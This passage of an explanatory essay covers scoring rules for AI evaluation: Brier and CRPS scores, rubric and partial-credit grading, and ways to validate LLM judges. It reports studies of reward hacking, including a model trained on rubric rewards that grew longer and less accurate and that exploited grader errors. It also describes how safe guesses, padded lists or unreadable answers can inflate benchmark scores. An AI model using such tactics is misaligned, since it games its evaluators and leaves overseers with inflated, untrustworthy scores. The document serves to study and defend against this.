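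The Brier score of the stated confidence doesn't solve everything either, because the model chooses the answer that it is then judging. The model that is always wrong and always says 0% gets a perfect Brier score of 0. An evaluator can prevent this by subtracting the Brier score from the mark for the answer. With $g$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $f$ for the stated confidence, the credit is

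$$g-(f-g)^2.$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the model maximizes its expected credit by stating confidence $p$, which gives $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. This grows with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its confidence honestly.

The formula also connects confidence to the penalties for wrong answers. Charging $t/(1-t)$ for an error is equivalent, after rescaling, to giving 1 for a correct answer, $t$ for abstaining and 0 for an error. Averaging the farmer's losses over all thresholds gave the Brier score. Averaging this rule in the same way, with the model answering whenever its stated confidence is above the threshold, gives

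$$fg+\int_f^1 t\,dt=\tfrac12\big(1+g-(f-g)^2\big),$$

which is the same credit apart from a constant and a factor of one half. In the last table, the model that always says 40% averages 0.16 on the credit, the model that says 80% or 20% averages 0.24, and the model that is always wrong gets 0.

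## Can safe guesses game graders that give AI answers partial credit?

Right-or-wrong grading works best for questions with one short answer. For ratings, rankings and essays, graders often give partial credit to answers that are close or contain some of the required points. A model may then score well with answers that are rarely far wrong, even if few are exactly right.

A safe guess can get too many marks for three reasons. The marking rule may reward it even when applied perfectly, the grader may misapply a sound rule, for example by accepting a vague statement as a match for a precise one, or the answer key may be wrong or incomplete. Only a flaw in the marking rule is impropriety, because only then can an answer other than the model's honest one have a higher expected score, by the model's own probabilities, even with a perfect grader and answer key.

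### Marks for being close

Suppose an AI system rates essays from 1 to 5, and a grader compares each rating with an expert's. The experts give ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to 5%, 20%, 50%, 20% and 5% of the essays. The credit for each answer is

$$1-\frac{|\text{error}|}{4},$$

so an exact match earns 1 and a rating that is off by one earns 0.75.

One model gives every essay a 3. It matches the expert's score half the time, is off by one 40% of the time and is off by two 10% of the time, for an average error of 0.6. Another model reads the essays. It matches the expert's score 60% of the time and is off by two the rest of the time, for an average error of 0.8.

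| Model | Credit for closeness | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers 3 | **0.85** | 0.50 |
| Reads the essays | 0.80 | **0.60** |

Squaring the errors wouldn't change the first column's ranking. If the credit were one minus a sixteenth of the squared error, the constant guess would get 0.95 and the other model 0.90. A rating of 3 is both the median and the mean of the experts' ratings, so it is the best constant guess under either rule.

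The model that reads the essays can improve its score by moving its ratings toward the middle. Suppose it matches the expert 60% of the time whatever the correct rating is. Extreme ratings are so rare that most of its 1s and 5s are wrong. In 10 out of every 13 cases where it answers 1, the expert's rating is 3. Changing all its 1s and 5s to 3 raises its closeness credit to 0.87 and its exact matches to 74%. It then beats the constant guess by 0.24 on exact matches but by only 0.02 on closeness. An evaluator with a few hundred essays could easily mistake a gap of 0.02 for luck.

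When the correct rating is 5, exact matching penalises a 4 as much as a 1. An evaluator can give credit for near misses without favouring the constant guess by asking for the probability of each rating and scoring these probabilities with the CRPS. Always saying 3 with certainty then has an average penalty of 0.60. Stating the base rates of the five ratings has a penalty of 0.47, and the model that reads the essays can get 0.36 by stating the probabilities that its reading supports.

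### Why rubrics reward long lists

For longer answers, such as medical advice, graders often use a rubric, which is a list of points that a good answer should contain. Suppose a grader adds $r$ marks for each point in the answer that matches the rubric and deducts $c$ marks for each one that doesn't. A point with probability $p$ of matching adds $pr-(1-p)c$ to the expected total, so it is worth including if

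$$p>\frac{c}{r+c}.$$

A test that deducts marks for wrong answers has the same kind of threshold. Without deductions the threshold is zero, so a model raises its expected score by including every point that has any chance of matching.

Suppose a model can list five possible causes of a patient's symptoms, with chances of 80%, 50%, 30%, 10% and 5% of being on the rubric. Each match earns one mark. The table shows the expected total at each stopping point if the model lists the causes from most to least likely.

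| Causes listed | No deduction | Half a mark per miss | One mark per miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | **0.60** |
| 2 | 1.30 | **0.95** | **0.60** |
| 3 | 1.60 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1.70 | 0.55 | −0.60 |
| 5 | **1.75** | 0.13 | −1.50 |

Real rubrics mostly resemble the column with no deduction. They may penalise particular faults, but an answer usually loses no points for a false claim that the rubric's author didn't anticipate. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 12,956 rubric items. Items that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and items about avoiding errors or other unwanted content carried 8.6%. The imbalance was smaller in HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, where the figures were 76.1% and 22.5%.

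Developers also use rubric marks as a reward in training, which gives a model many chances to learn which answers earn high marks. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical questions, with a fairly reliable grader marking its answers. They asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to compare the trained model with the original. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them.

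Without the rubrics, the trained model improved only on completeness, by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale. It lost 0.85 points on factual correctness, 1.10 on relevance and 2.91 on conciseness. Its answers became much longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones.

That is what the threshold predicts when extra points carry no deduction, but it doesn't prove that the missing deductions caused the change. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and ran each version of the training only once. A direct test would be to train the same model with several different deductions and count the doubtful points in its answers. No such experiment seems to have appeared, though Mahmoud and colleagues suggest changing the weights and adding penalties as a next step.

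Penalties can also fail because of how the grader adds up the marks. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula for rubric rewards. The grader adds the weights of the criteria that apply to the answer, with negative weights for faults, and divides by the total of the positive weights. Results below 0 are raised to 0, and those above 1 are lowered to 1.

Because of the lower limit in this formula, a guess can never score worse than a blank answer, even when it is probably wrong. Suppose a model's guess has a 10% chance of earning the full positive weight and a 90% chance of triggering an equally large penalty. Without the limit, the guess would have an expected reward of −0.8, and the model would do better to leave the answer blank. With the limit, the guess has an expected reward of 0.1, while a blank answer gets 0.

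*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* focuses more on another fault of the formula, that meeting easy criteria can make up for missing a critical one. An answer that doesn't tell someone with chest pain to call an ambulance can recover the lost marks by meeting several minor criteria. A grader could instead give credit for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them. The minor criteria in a group then can't make up for the critical one, but an extra claim still doesn't lower the score unless the group includes something the answer must avoid.

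*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes ignoring a random selection of the criteria at each training step, to stop a model from relying on stock phrases that satisfy the same criterion on every question. But if the rubric has no deductions, adding a point to an answer can't lower the reward whichever criteria remain, so listing everything is still the best strategy.

### Partial credit in a forecasting benchmark

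FutureX is a live benchmark that asks AI systems about events in the coming days, such as which car will top a popularity ranking. According to *FutureX* (2025), its designers dropped most of the yes-or-no questions taken from prediction sites, partly because random guessing would get half of them right. This cut the number of questions from those sites from 193 to 36 in one week.

*Diverse by Reasoning* (Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses FutureX's scoring function for past FutureX questions. Most of the total score comes from questions with partial credit.

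| Level | Type of answer | Credit | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One option | 1 for an exact match, otherwise 0 | 10% |
| 2 | A set of options | F1 score | 20% |
| 3 and 4 | An ordered list | 1 for an exact match, otherwise 0.8 × the share of the correct items that the answer includes | 30% and 40% |

The F1 score is twice the number of correct items in the answer, divided by the number of items in the answer plus the number in the correct set. If the size of the correct set is known, adding another item raises the expected F1 score whenever that item's chance of being correct is more than half the current expected score.

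In the earlier example, three candidates have chances of 40%, 35% and 25%, and exactly one will win. Naming only the favourite has an expected F1 score of 0.40. Naming the top two raises it to 0.50, because the answer includes the winner 75% of the time and scores two thirds when it does. Adding the third candidate leaves it at 0.50. A forecaster therefore does better by naming two or three candidates, even when they know that only one can win.

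The rule for ordered lists could encourage much longer answers. The formula given by Chetlapalli and colleagues divides by the length of the correct list, however long the answer is, so the only penalty for adding wrong items is losing the chance of an exact match. Suppose the correct answer is a single car and the favourite has a 40% chance of being right. Naming the favourite has an expected credit of 0.40, while listing five cars with a 90% chance of including the right one has an expected credit of 0.72. FutureX could prevent this by fixing the number of items in the question or cutting off long answers. There seems to be no published test of whether any system has gained from giving longer lists.

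Safe answers can score well even when every answer must list the same number of items. In a ranking of three films, naming the right films in the wrong order earns 0.80, and getting two of the three earns 0.53. Rankings often change slowly, so a system could collect much of this credit by copying last week's list. When Chetlapalli and colleagues combined the answers of all 25 models they tested on FutureX's past questions, the overall score was 0.296. The question levels differ too much to compare that score directly with 0.53, but it would be useful to know what last week's lists would have scored on the same questions.

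A system could also raise its score by returning nonsense on difficult questions, because the benchmark drops unreadable answers from the average instead of marking them wrong. Chetlapalli and colleagues followed this practice for individual models. They recognised the same danger when a group of models couldn't agree on an answer, and counted those cases as misses. Only 40 of the 2,500 answers from individual models were unusable, too few to suggest that any model was exploiting the rule.

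FutureX was still running weekly evaluations in September 2026. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) reports results from three of them. Its main comparison leaves out the open-ended questions in levels 3 and 4 because the paper focuses on probability forecasts. Those levels carry 70% of the weight in the full score.

### Graders that make mistakes

A sound marking rule is of little use if the grader can't apply it. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that constant replies unrelated to the questions reached top-ranked scores on three benchmarks marked by LLM judges.

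Newer tests have had mixed results. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, replaced students' answers to science questions with fixed phrases such as "I don't know". The grader, Qwen 2.5-72B, had the question, a reference answer and a rubric, and it rejected over 90% of these replies. But it was too lenient with students' real answers, often marking irrelevant ones as partly correct. Its grades matched the human labels 57% of the time when it chose among five grades, compared with 76% when it judged only whether an answer was correct.

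However, a grader can easily reject "I don't know." A safe answer would more likely be fluent, relevant and too general to be wrong. Deng and colleagues' experiment is one of the closest tests of constant replies to a grader with a rubric, but it doesn't cover such answers. No published study seems to have had a current LLM judge mark both these answers and a capable model's ordinary answers to compare them.

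The nearest evidence comes from rewriting texts without adding information. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, tried six kinds of rewriting on peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. These included adding empty sentences, making every claim sound tentative and making every claim as strong as possible. Four LLM judges compared the texts with reference answers. Depending on the judge, rewriting significantly raised marks in 18 to 26 of 30 tests. Strengthening the claims raised GPT-5-mini's marks on five of the seven datasets.

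Xu and colleagues also replaced texts with fluent ones that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote from very little material, such as the question alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was supposed to mark these lower, but its marks for medical answers rose by 1.18 standard deviations. This may be because the judge rewards plausible generalities, or because some of the replacements were better answers. The four judges weren't the newest models, since later versions of Claude Sonnet and GPT's mini model were already available when the paper appeared in August 2026.

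*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier findings that automated graders prefer longer answers regardless of quality. A grader with this bias would strengthen a rubric's incentive to list everything.

Graders also give partial credit where the rule allows none. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four models mark 224 handwritten answers from high-school mathematics exams. The table shows how often each model's mark was at least two points away from the expert's, both for these answers and for 224 solutions that language models wrote to the same problems.

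| Grader | Students' answers | AI-written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | **26.3%** | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.7% | **12.8%** |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.7% | 43.4% |

A second human grader marked 50 of the students' answers and was never off by two points. In 26 of its 64 large errors on students' work, Gemini misjudged how severely to treat a mistake, and it often gave credit for reasoning that wasn't there. Error rates were lower on AI-written answers, which are more relevant to AI benchmarks, but even Gemini made a large error on about one in eight of them.

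Training can make a grader's mistakes more common because the model learns which ones earn it credit. In their medical experiments, Mahmoud and colleagues had three stronger judges check each rubric point for which the model had newly earned credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of these credits that all three judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The model's overall quality still fell with both graders, by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini and 0.95 points with GPT-OSS-120B.

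### When the answer key is wrong

FutureX collects its correct answers automatically. Its software visits the relevant websites several times a day, and a language model extracts the result from each page. The designers acknowledge that some extracted answers were wrong or missing at first, and they reviewed these by hand to improve the instructions.

Random errors in an answer key lower everyone's marks but don't make the scoring rule improper. As with wrong labels in training data, the Brier score still rewards an honest forecast, but it is a forecast of the answer in the key rather than the true answer.

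Predictable errors are worse, because a model can learn to repeat them. If the person who wrote the answer key believes a common myth, a model that repeats the myth will score higher than one that corrects it. Xu and colleagues expect reference answers to limit grading more as language models become more capable than the individual people who write the answers. They suggest using panels of experts or combining the answers of several models.

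### Proper scores for written answers

A proper scoring rule needs a probability, but a written answer usually doesn't contain one. Wu and Hartline (2024) address this in *ElicitationGPT* by turning the text into a series of yes-or-no statements. They tested the method on university courses where students review each other's homework and an instructor reviews it too.

A language model first summarises the instructor's reviews of one assignment into a list of points, such as whether the first step of a proof is correct. It then works out each point's base rate, which is how often the point holds across the submissions. For each student review, it records whether the student agrees with each point, disagrees or doesn't mention it, and not mentioning a point counts as stating its base rate.

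Suppose the first step is wrong in 20% of the submissions. The table shows the credit for each possible review and the expected credit for a student who hasn't read the homework.

| The review says | Step is wrong | Step is correct | Expected credit without reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The step is wrong | 1 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| The step is correct | 0 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Nothing, or "I don't know" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

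(The paper's printed formula for text swaps the credits for the two kinds of wrong statement. This seems to be a slip, since it would let a student gain by always choosing the more common answer.)

A student who reads the homework and correctly identifies every wrong step scores 0.7 on average, while someone who hasn't read it scores 0.5 on average whatever they write. Always saying that a step is correct would be right 80% of the time, but the low credit for an unsurprising statement cancels out that advantage.

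Wu and Hartline prove that this protection holds even if the language model misreads the reviews. The language model turns any review written without looking at the homework into some fixed set of statements. Because the homework is effectively a random draw from the collection that supplied the base rates, no fixed set of statements can have a better expected score under a proper rule than the base rates themselves. The student can get the base rates' score by writing "I don't know".

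Their proof that students should honestly report what they know requires much stronger assumptions. The language model must read every review correctly, and each student must either know the truth about a point or know nothing beyond the base rate. The proof therefore doesn't cover a student who is 30% sure that the step is wrong. That student expects a score of 0.56 for saying that it is wrong, 0.50 for saying nothing and 0.44 for saying that it is correct, so they maximize their expected score by asserting something they think is probably false. As with Peirce's score for tornado warnings, the threshold for saying that the step is wrong is the base rate.

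In three courses, the most consistent of Wu and Hartline's four versions had rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.65 with the instructor's marks for the reviews. Asking GPT-4 for a mark did better in two courses, with 0.84 and 0.73, and worse in the third, with 0.43. In all three, the proper score agreed with students' overall grades better than GPT-4's marks did. But the courses had only 12 to 24 students each, and choosing the best version after seeing the results makes the method look better than it is. Wu and Hartline suggest that such scores could improve the training of language models, but they didn't test this.

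*Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (2025) builds on this work by searching among proper rules for the one that best matches human preferences. Xu and colleagues use a different method, which doesn't need a base rate for every point. It splits the reference answer into statements and uses a language model to check which of them the candidate answer supports. It then checks the same candidate answer against a reference answer to an unrelated question in the same way, and subtracts the second result from the first.

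Giving the same reply to every question earns an average score of zero under this method. The matching and unrelated references come from the same collection, so on average they support that reply equally, even if the language model makes mistakes. None of the rewriting strategies significantly raised the score in any of the 30 tests. But the method's rank correlations with human ratings were between 0.20 and 0.47 on four datasets, compared with 0.26 to 0.63 for GPT-5-mini as an ordinary judge.

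The subtraction removes credit for generalities that would fit any question, but it may not discourage a long list of guesses specific to the question. Each guess might match the right reference and is unlikely to match an unrelated one, so it can raise the score and will rarely lower it. To discourage such lists, an evaluator would still need to check the extra claims and deduct marks for the false ones.

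## Could a grader that always gives the same mark pass validation?

Developers trust an automated grader when its marks match human marks on a sample of answers. They have to choose how to measure that match, and a grader that gives every answer the same mark does well on several common measures.

In this version of the essay-rating example, the AI system is the grader being tested, and there are three possible graders. The first always gives a 3, the experts' most common mark. The second reads the essays, matches the expert's mark 60% of the time and is off by two points otherwise. The third does the same as the second but changes all its 1s and 5s to 3.

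| Measure | Always 3 | Reads the essays | Reads, but never gives 1 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 50% | 60% | **74%** |
| Agreement within one point | **90%** | 60% | 74% |
| Mean absolute error | 0.60 | 0.80 | **0.52** |
| Correlation | undefined | **0.30** | 0.14 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.46 | **0.58** |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0 | **0.29** | 0.13 |

The first three measures compare the marks directly. Exact agreement is the share of essays on which grader and expert give the same mark, and agreement within one point also counts essays on which their marks differ by one. The constant grader has much higher agreement within one point than the grader that reads the essays, and it also has a lower mean absolute error.

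Correlation measures how closely two sets of marks rise and fall together. It is undefined for a constant grader, because the formula divides by the spread of the grader's marks, which is zero.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect after shuffling the grader's marks at random among the essays, then

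$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

For the grader that reads the essays, $p_e$ is 26%, which gives a kappa of 0.46. Shuffling a constant grader's marks doesn't change how often they agree with the reference marks, so its kappa is always 0.

Quadratic weighted kappa applies the same idea to squared differences, so being off by two counts four times as much as being off by one. It is one minus the ratio of the actual average squared difference to the average after shuffling, so a constant grader again gets 0.

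### A reviewer that always says 6

AI reviews of scientific papers provide a real case. In *Beyond Rating*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested 15 AI reviewers on 1,000 machine-learning papers from the NeurIPS and ICLR conferences. They measured the quality of the written reviews in several ways, and the accuracy of the ratings by mean absolute error. They converted all human ratings to a scale of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, where 6 means marginally above the acceptance threshold.

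| Human rating | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reviews | 2 | 390 | 954 | 1,620 | 691 | 9 |

The paper doesn't report how a constant rating would do, but we can calculate it from the table of ratings. A grader that always gives a 6 would be off by 5 points on two reviews, by 3 on 390, by 1 on 954, by 2 on 691 and by 4 on nine. That adds up to 3,552 points over 3,666 reviews, a mean absolute error of 0.97.

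| Reviewer | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| DeepReviewer-14B, trained for reviewing | **0.85** |
| OpenReviewer-8B, trained for reviewing | 0.86 |
| Always 6 (calculated from the table of ratings) | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.14 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.52 |

The constant rating beats 13 of the 15 AI reviewers, though it is nearly tied with DeepSeek-V3.2 and one of the Qwen models. Choosing 6 takes very little hindsight. The 1,000 papers are a random sample from a collection of more than 16,000, so someone looking only at the other papers would almost certainly have chosen the same number.

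Li and colleagues do not state whether they measured error against each human review or against each paper's average rating. The constant rating's error of 0.97 is against individual reviews. It would probably do better against averages, because the distance from 6 to an average of several ratings is never more than the average distance from 6 to each rating. Papers had three to five reviews, so giving every paper equal weight would also change the figure slightly. Li and colleagues also do not report the error between human reviewers, so it is hard to tell how much anyone could improve on 0.85.

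They noticed part of the problem. The small model Qwen3-8B had a lower error than GPT-5.2 (1.03 against 1.14), although they judged its reviews much thinner. They suggest that a model can fit ratings that cluster around 5 and 6 without reviewing well. They also found that rewording the prompt could change the error a lot without improving the reviews. With a neutral prompt, the Qwen and Llama models mostly gave ratings from 8 to 10. A model that always gave 8 would have an error of 2.21, so a developer could halve a generous model's error just by making it stricter.

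Despite this, Li and colleagues use the error in ratings to validate their measures of the text. Their best evidence is a correlation of −0.78 between a model's error and the share of human criticisms that its reviews also made. This correlation is based on only nine general-purpose models and is mostly due to two Llama models with errors above 2.3. Without those two, it is about −0.27, calculated from the paper's rounded figures. Finding the same weaknesses as human reviewers may well be a good sign in a reviewer, but agreement with their ratings is weak evidence of that.

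### Exact match against kappa

Many LLM judges choose the better of two answers instead of giving marks. The usual check is exact match, the share of pairs on which the judge chooses the same answer as a person. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared exact match with kappa for 21 judges from nine providers, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They collected about 541,000 judgments across three benchmarks.

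On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people have compared in pairs, exact match was 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, with an exact match of 85%. The average gap on MT-Bench was 38.6 points. It was about 24 points on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, and about 10 on RewardBench, where people have marked one answer in each pair as better.

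Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between exact match and kappa to chance agreement, but chance can explain only a small part of it on MT-Bench. People could choose either answer or call a tie, and the paper puts chance agreement at about one third. An exact match of 85% would then give a kappa of 0.78, but the paper reports about 0.48. The rest of the gap probably arises because the two measures cover different pairs. The paper's exact match leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. A kappa of 0.48 corresponds to agreement on about 65% of all pairs, which is plausible if judges rarely recognised ties. The gap is therefore real, but it combines two faults of the headline figure, which counts lucky matches and leaves out the hardest cases.

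A judge can also look reliable by always choosing the first answer, because its verdicts won't change when the test is repeated. Norman and colleagues ran judges several times on the same pairs of answers and measured how consistent their verdicts were. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent, scoring 0.992 out of 1. But when they showed it each pair in both orders, it favoured one position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. They recommend swapping the order of the answers as well as repeating the test.

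In *MAGIC* (Jordan, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a small study of essay feedback, kappa seems to have revealed a nearly constant judge. The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, compared feedback from an AI system with feedback from human experts, and preferred the AI's every time on two criteria, specificity and overall helpfulness. When the researchers judged 12 of these pairs, the judge's kappa with their verdicts was exactly 0 on both criteria, as it must be for a judge that always gives the same verdict. Two of the researchers had kappas of 0.80 and 0.53 with each other. A kappa of 0 doesn't show how often the judge was right, though. If the researchers had preferred the AI's feedback in 10 of the 12 pairs, the judge would have matched them 83% of the time.

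### Marks that bunch in the middle

Few real graders give exactly the same mark every time, but many stay close to the middle of the scale. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) had language models mark nearly 40,000 student essays, some with one overall mark and others with separate marks for qualities such as grammar and organisation. On all ten kinds of mark, and with both prompts, the marks from their best model, Llama 3.1 70B, had a smaller standard deviation than the human marks. Jordan and colleagues saw the same pattern with Gemma 3 12B on 48 essays from a graduate admissions test. The human marks covered the whole range from 0 to 6, while the model's clustered near the middle. Both models are fairly small and old, so this is only weak evidence about the newest graders.

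Kucia and colleagues argue that a narrow range of marks makes it harder to tell excellent essays from poor ones. But a grader that reports its best estimates should bunch its marks somewhat, because when it is unsure about an essay, its best estimate of the human mark lies closer to the average. If its estimates minimize squared error and have a correlation of $r$ with the human marks, their standard deviation is $r$ times that of the human marks.

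By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B's marks varied too much. When it gave essays overall marks from 1 to 6 using a detailed prompt, its quadratic weighted kappa was 0.60 and its average bias was almost zero, which together imply a correlation of about 0.6 with the human marks. The human marks had a standard deviation of 1.01, so the best estimates at that correlation would have had a standard deviation of about 0.6, but the model's marks had a standard deviation of 0.91.

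Quadratic weighted kappa rewards that extra variation. For grader's marks $x$ and human marks $y$, it equals

$$\kappa_w=\frac{2\,\text{cov}(x,y)}{\text{var}(x)+\text{var}(y)+(\bar x-\bar y)^2},$$

because the bottom line is the average squared difference after shuffling, and the actual average is smaller by twice the covariance. For a given correlation and no bias, this is highest when the grader's marks are as spread out as the human ones. Take a grader whose best estimates have a correlation of 0.6 with the human marks.

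| What the grader reports | Average squared error, as a share of human variance | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Its best estimates | **0.64** | 0.53 |
| The same estimates, stretched to the human spread | 0.80 | **0.60** |

A grader can therefore game absolute error by moving uncertain marks toward the middle of the scale, and quadratic weighted kappa by moving them away from it. In the essay example, changing the 1s and 5s to 3 lowered the absolute error from 0.80 to 0.52 but reduced quadratic weighted kappa from 0.29 to 0.13.

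The formula also helps to explain some alarming results. When Llama 3.1 70B marked grammar on a scale from 1 to 5, with a prompt that only named each quality, its quadratic weighted kappa was just 0.20, partly because its marks were 1.04 points too low on average. Adding 1.04 to every mark would raise kappa to about 0.49, ignoring rounding and the maximum mark of 5. Kucia and colleagues recommend this kind of correction, using a small set of essays with human marks. For most combinations of model, prompt and quality they tested on that set of essays, five essays were enough to detect the bias.

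### What kappa and correlation miss

Kappa detects a constant grader, but it also changes with the mix of answers in the sample. Suppose a grader flags 80% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags about 4% of safe ones.

| Share of answers that are unsafe | Exact agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | **95%** | 0.59 |
| 50% | 88% | **0.76** |

The grader performs equally well in both rows, but the two measures rank the results in opposite order. A grader's kappa on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its kappa on another, and so are the labels, such as "moderate" or "substantial" agreement, that researchers attach to fixed ranges of kappa. A grader can also improve its kappa by shifting its threshold for flagging an answer, as with the Heidke score for tornado forecasts.

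The standard way of loading RewardBench puts the better answer first in every pair, so a judge that always chooses the first answer has an exact match of 100%. Norman and colleagues point out that kappa can't identify such a judge, because it is 0 for every judge when the human label never varies. After they put the answers in random order, the judges had kappas between 0.62 and 0.90.

Quadratic weighted kappa and correlation are both higher when the essays vary more in quality. Suppose a grader's marks equal the human marks plus random errors with a variance of 0.8. On the essays in the first example, where the human marks also have a variance of 0.8, its quadratic weighted kappa is 0.67. If the human marks were spread evenly from 1 to 6, the same errors would give 0.88. Jordan and colleagues report 0.81 for their best system, but they used published examples for people preparing for the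 test. These probably include more very good and very bad essays than a normal batch, so the system's kappa may be lower on a normal batch.

Correlation also doesn't measure how harsh a grader is. A grader that marks every answer two points lower than a human does has a correlation of 1 with the human marks. A less obvious problem arises when a developer uses marks to pick the best of several answers to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 mark four answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale of 0 to 100. The marks had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores, which many developers would accept. But picking the answer with the highest mark achieved only 21% of the improvement that always picking the best answer would bring over picking at random.

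Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts get better answers than others whichever model responds, and GPT-5's marks partly reflected this. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation fell to 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different marks, and two answers to the same prompt got the same mark 67% of the time.

A grader could do much better on correlation and still be useless for picking the best answer. In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts account for 81% of the variance in the reference scores. If a grader gave all four answers to a prompt the average reference score for that prompt, its marks would have a correlation of $\sqrt{0.81}=0.90$ with the reference scores, but it would pick the best answer no more often than chance.

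### Keeping the judge's doubts

A language model that gives a mark first calculates a probability for every possible mark. Normally it then outputs the most likely one, the mode, and discards the other probabilities. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested using the mean of the distribution instead. Across four judges and several ways of asking for a verdict, the mean agreed with people's choices more often than the mode did in 92 of 120 comparisons.

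These results are for two of the judges, which marked each answer separately from 1 to 9 without writing reasoning. The squared error compares the strength of the judge's preference with the share of people who preferred each answer.

| Judge | RewardBench accuracy, mode | RewardBench accuracy, mean | MT-Bench squared error, mode | MT-Bench squared error, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | **88.0%** | 0.145 | **0.097** |
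| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | **79.3%** | 0.142 | **0.104** |

Ties explain nearly all of the gain in accuracy from using the mean mark instead of the most likely one. GPT-4o's most likely mark was the same for both answers in 17% of the RewardBench pairs, and each tie counted as half correct. The means still differed slightly in those pairs, and the better answer had the higher mean 72% of the time. This adds almost four percentage points to accuracy.

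A constant judge that called every pair a tie also gives a baseline for the squared errors. People unanimously preferred one answer in 1,132 of the 1,814 MT-Bench pairs, and the constant judge would have an error of 0.25 on each of those, so its average error would be at least 0.156. Both judges' errors are only slightly below that using the mode, but well below it using the mean.

Asking a judge to write out its reasoning before giving a mark often made the results worse. When GPT-4o did this, the standard deviation of its distribution fell from 0.103 to 0.039, on a scale where marks span a range of 1. Wang and colleagues think that the judge commits to one line of reasoning, which removes its initial uncertainty. Their judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may behave differently.

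Norman and colleagues note that most of the providers they used don't reveal these probabilities. An evaluator can instead ask the judge to state a probability in words. When Landesberg asked GPT-5 for the probability that one answer was better than another, the stated probabilities had a calibration error of 0.12, compared with 0.27 for the probabilities behind its output.

### Scoring the distribution against human marks

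A grader that states a probability for each possible mark is forecasting the mark a human would give. If an evaluator scores that forecast with a proper rule such as the CRPS, the grader can't improve its expected score by moving marks toward or away from the middle.

On the conference reviews, always predicting a rating of 6 has a CRPS of 0.97, the same as its absolute error. Predicting the overall distribution of ratings for every paper has a CRPS of 0.74. That forecast doesn't require reading the papers either, so an AI reviewer has to beat 0.74. If the errors in *Beyond Rating* refer to single reviews, even the best specialised reviewer does worse, at 0.85. This doesn't prove that the reviewer learned nothing from the papers, since it had to give a single rating and couldn't express doubt.

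The method also uses disagreement between human graders. Suppose half of all experts would give an essay a 2 and the other half a 4. A grader that says 2, 3 or 4 has an expected absolute error of 1, so absolute error doesn't show whether the grader predicted the disagreement. A grader that gives 50% to each of 2 and 4 has an expected CRPS of 0.5. The evaluator can score the forecast against each expert's mark separately, and doesn't need to average the marks or ask another expert to resolve the disagreement.

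The CRPS depends on the numbers attached to the marks. On the conference scale, the step from 6 to 8 counts twice as much as the step from 5 to 6, which may not be what reviewers intend. A proper score also rewards a grader for predicting human marks, even when those marks reflect prejudice.

If a judge will be used to choose between answers to the same prompt, the evaluator should score those choices. The judge can give a probability that a person would prefer the first answer, and the evaluator can calculate the Brier score of that probability. A judge that estimates only how good answers to a prompt usually are has to assign 50% to every pair. Its Brier score is then 0.25 whenever people prefer one of the two answers, even if its marks correlate well with people's marks across prompts.

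## Does training on a proper score make a language model's confidence honest?

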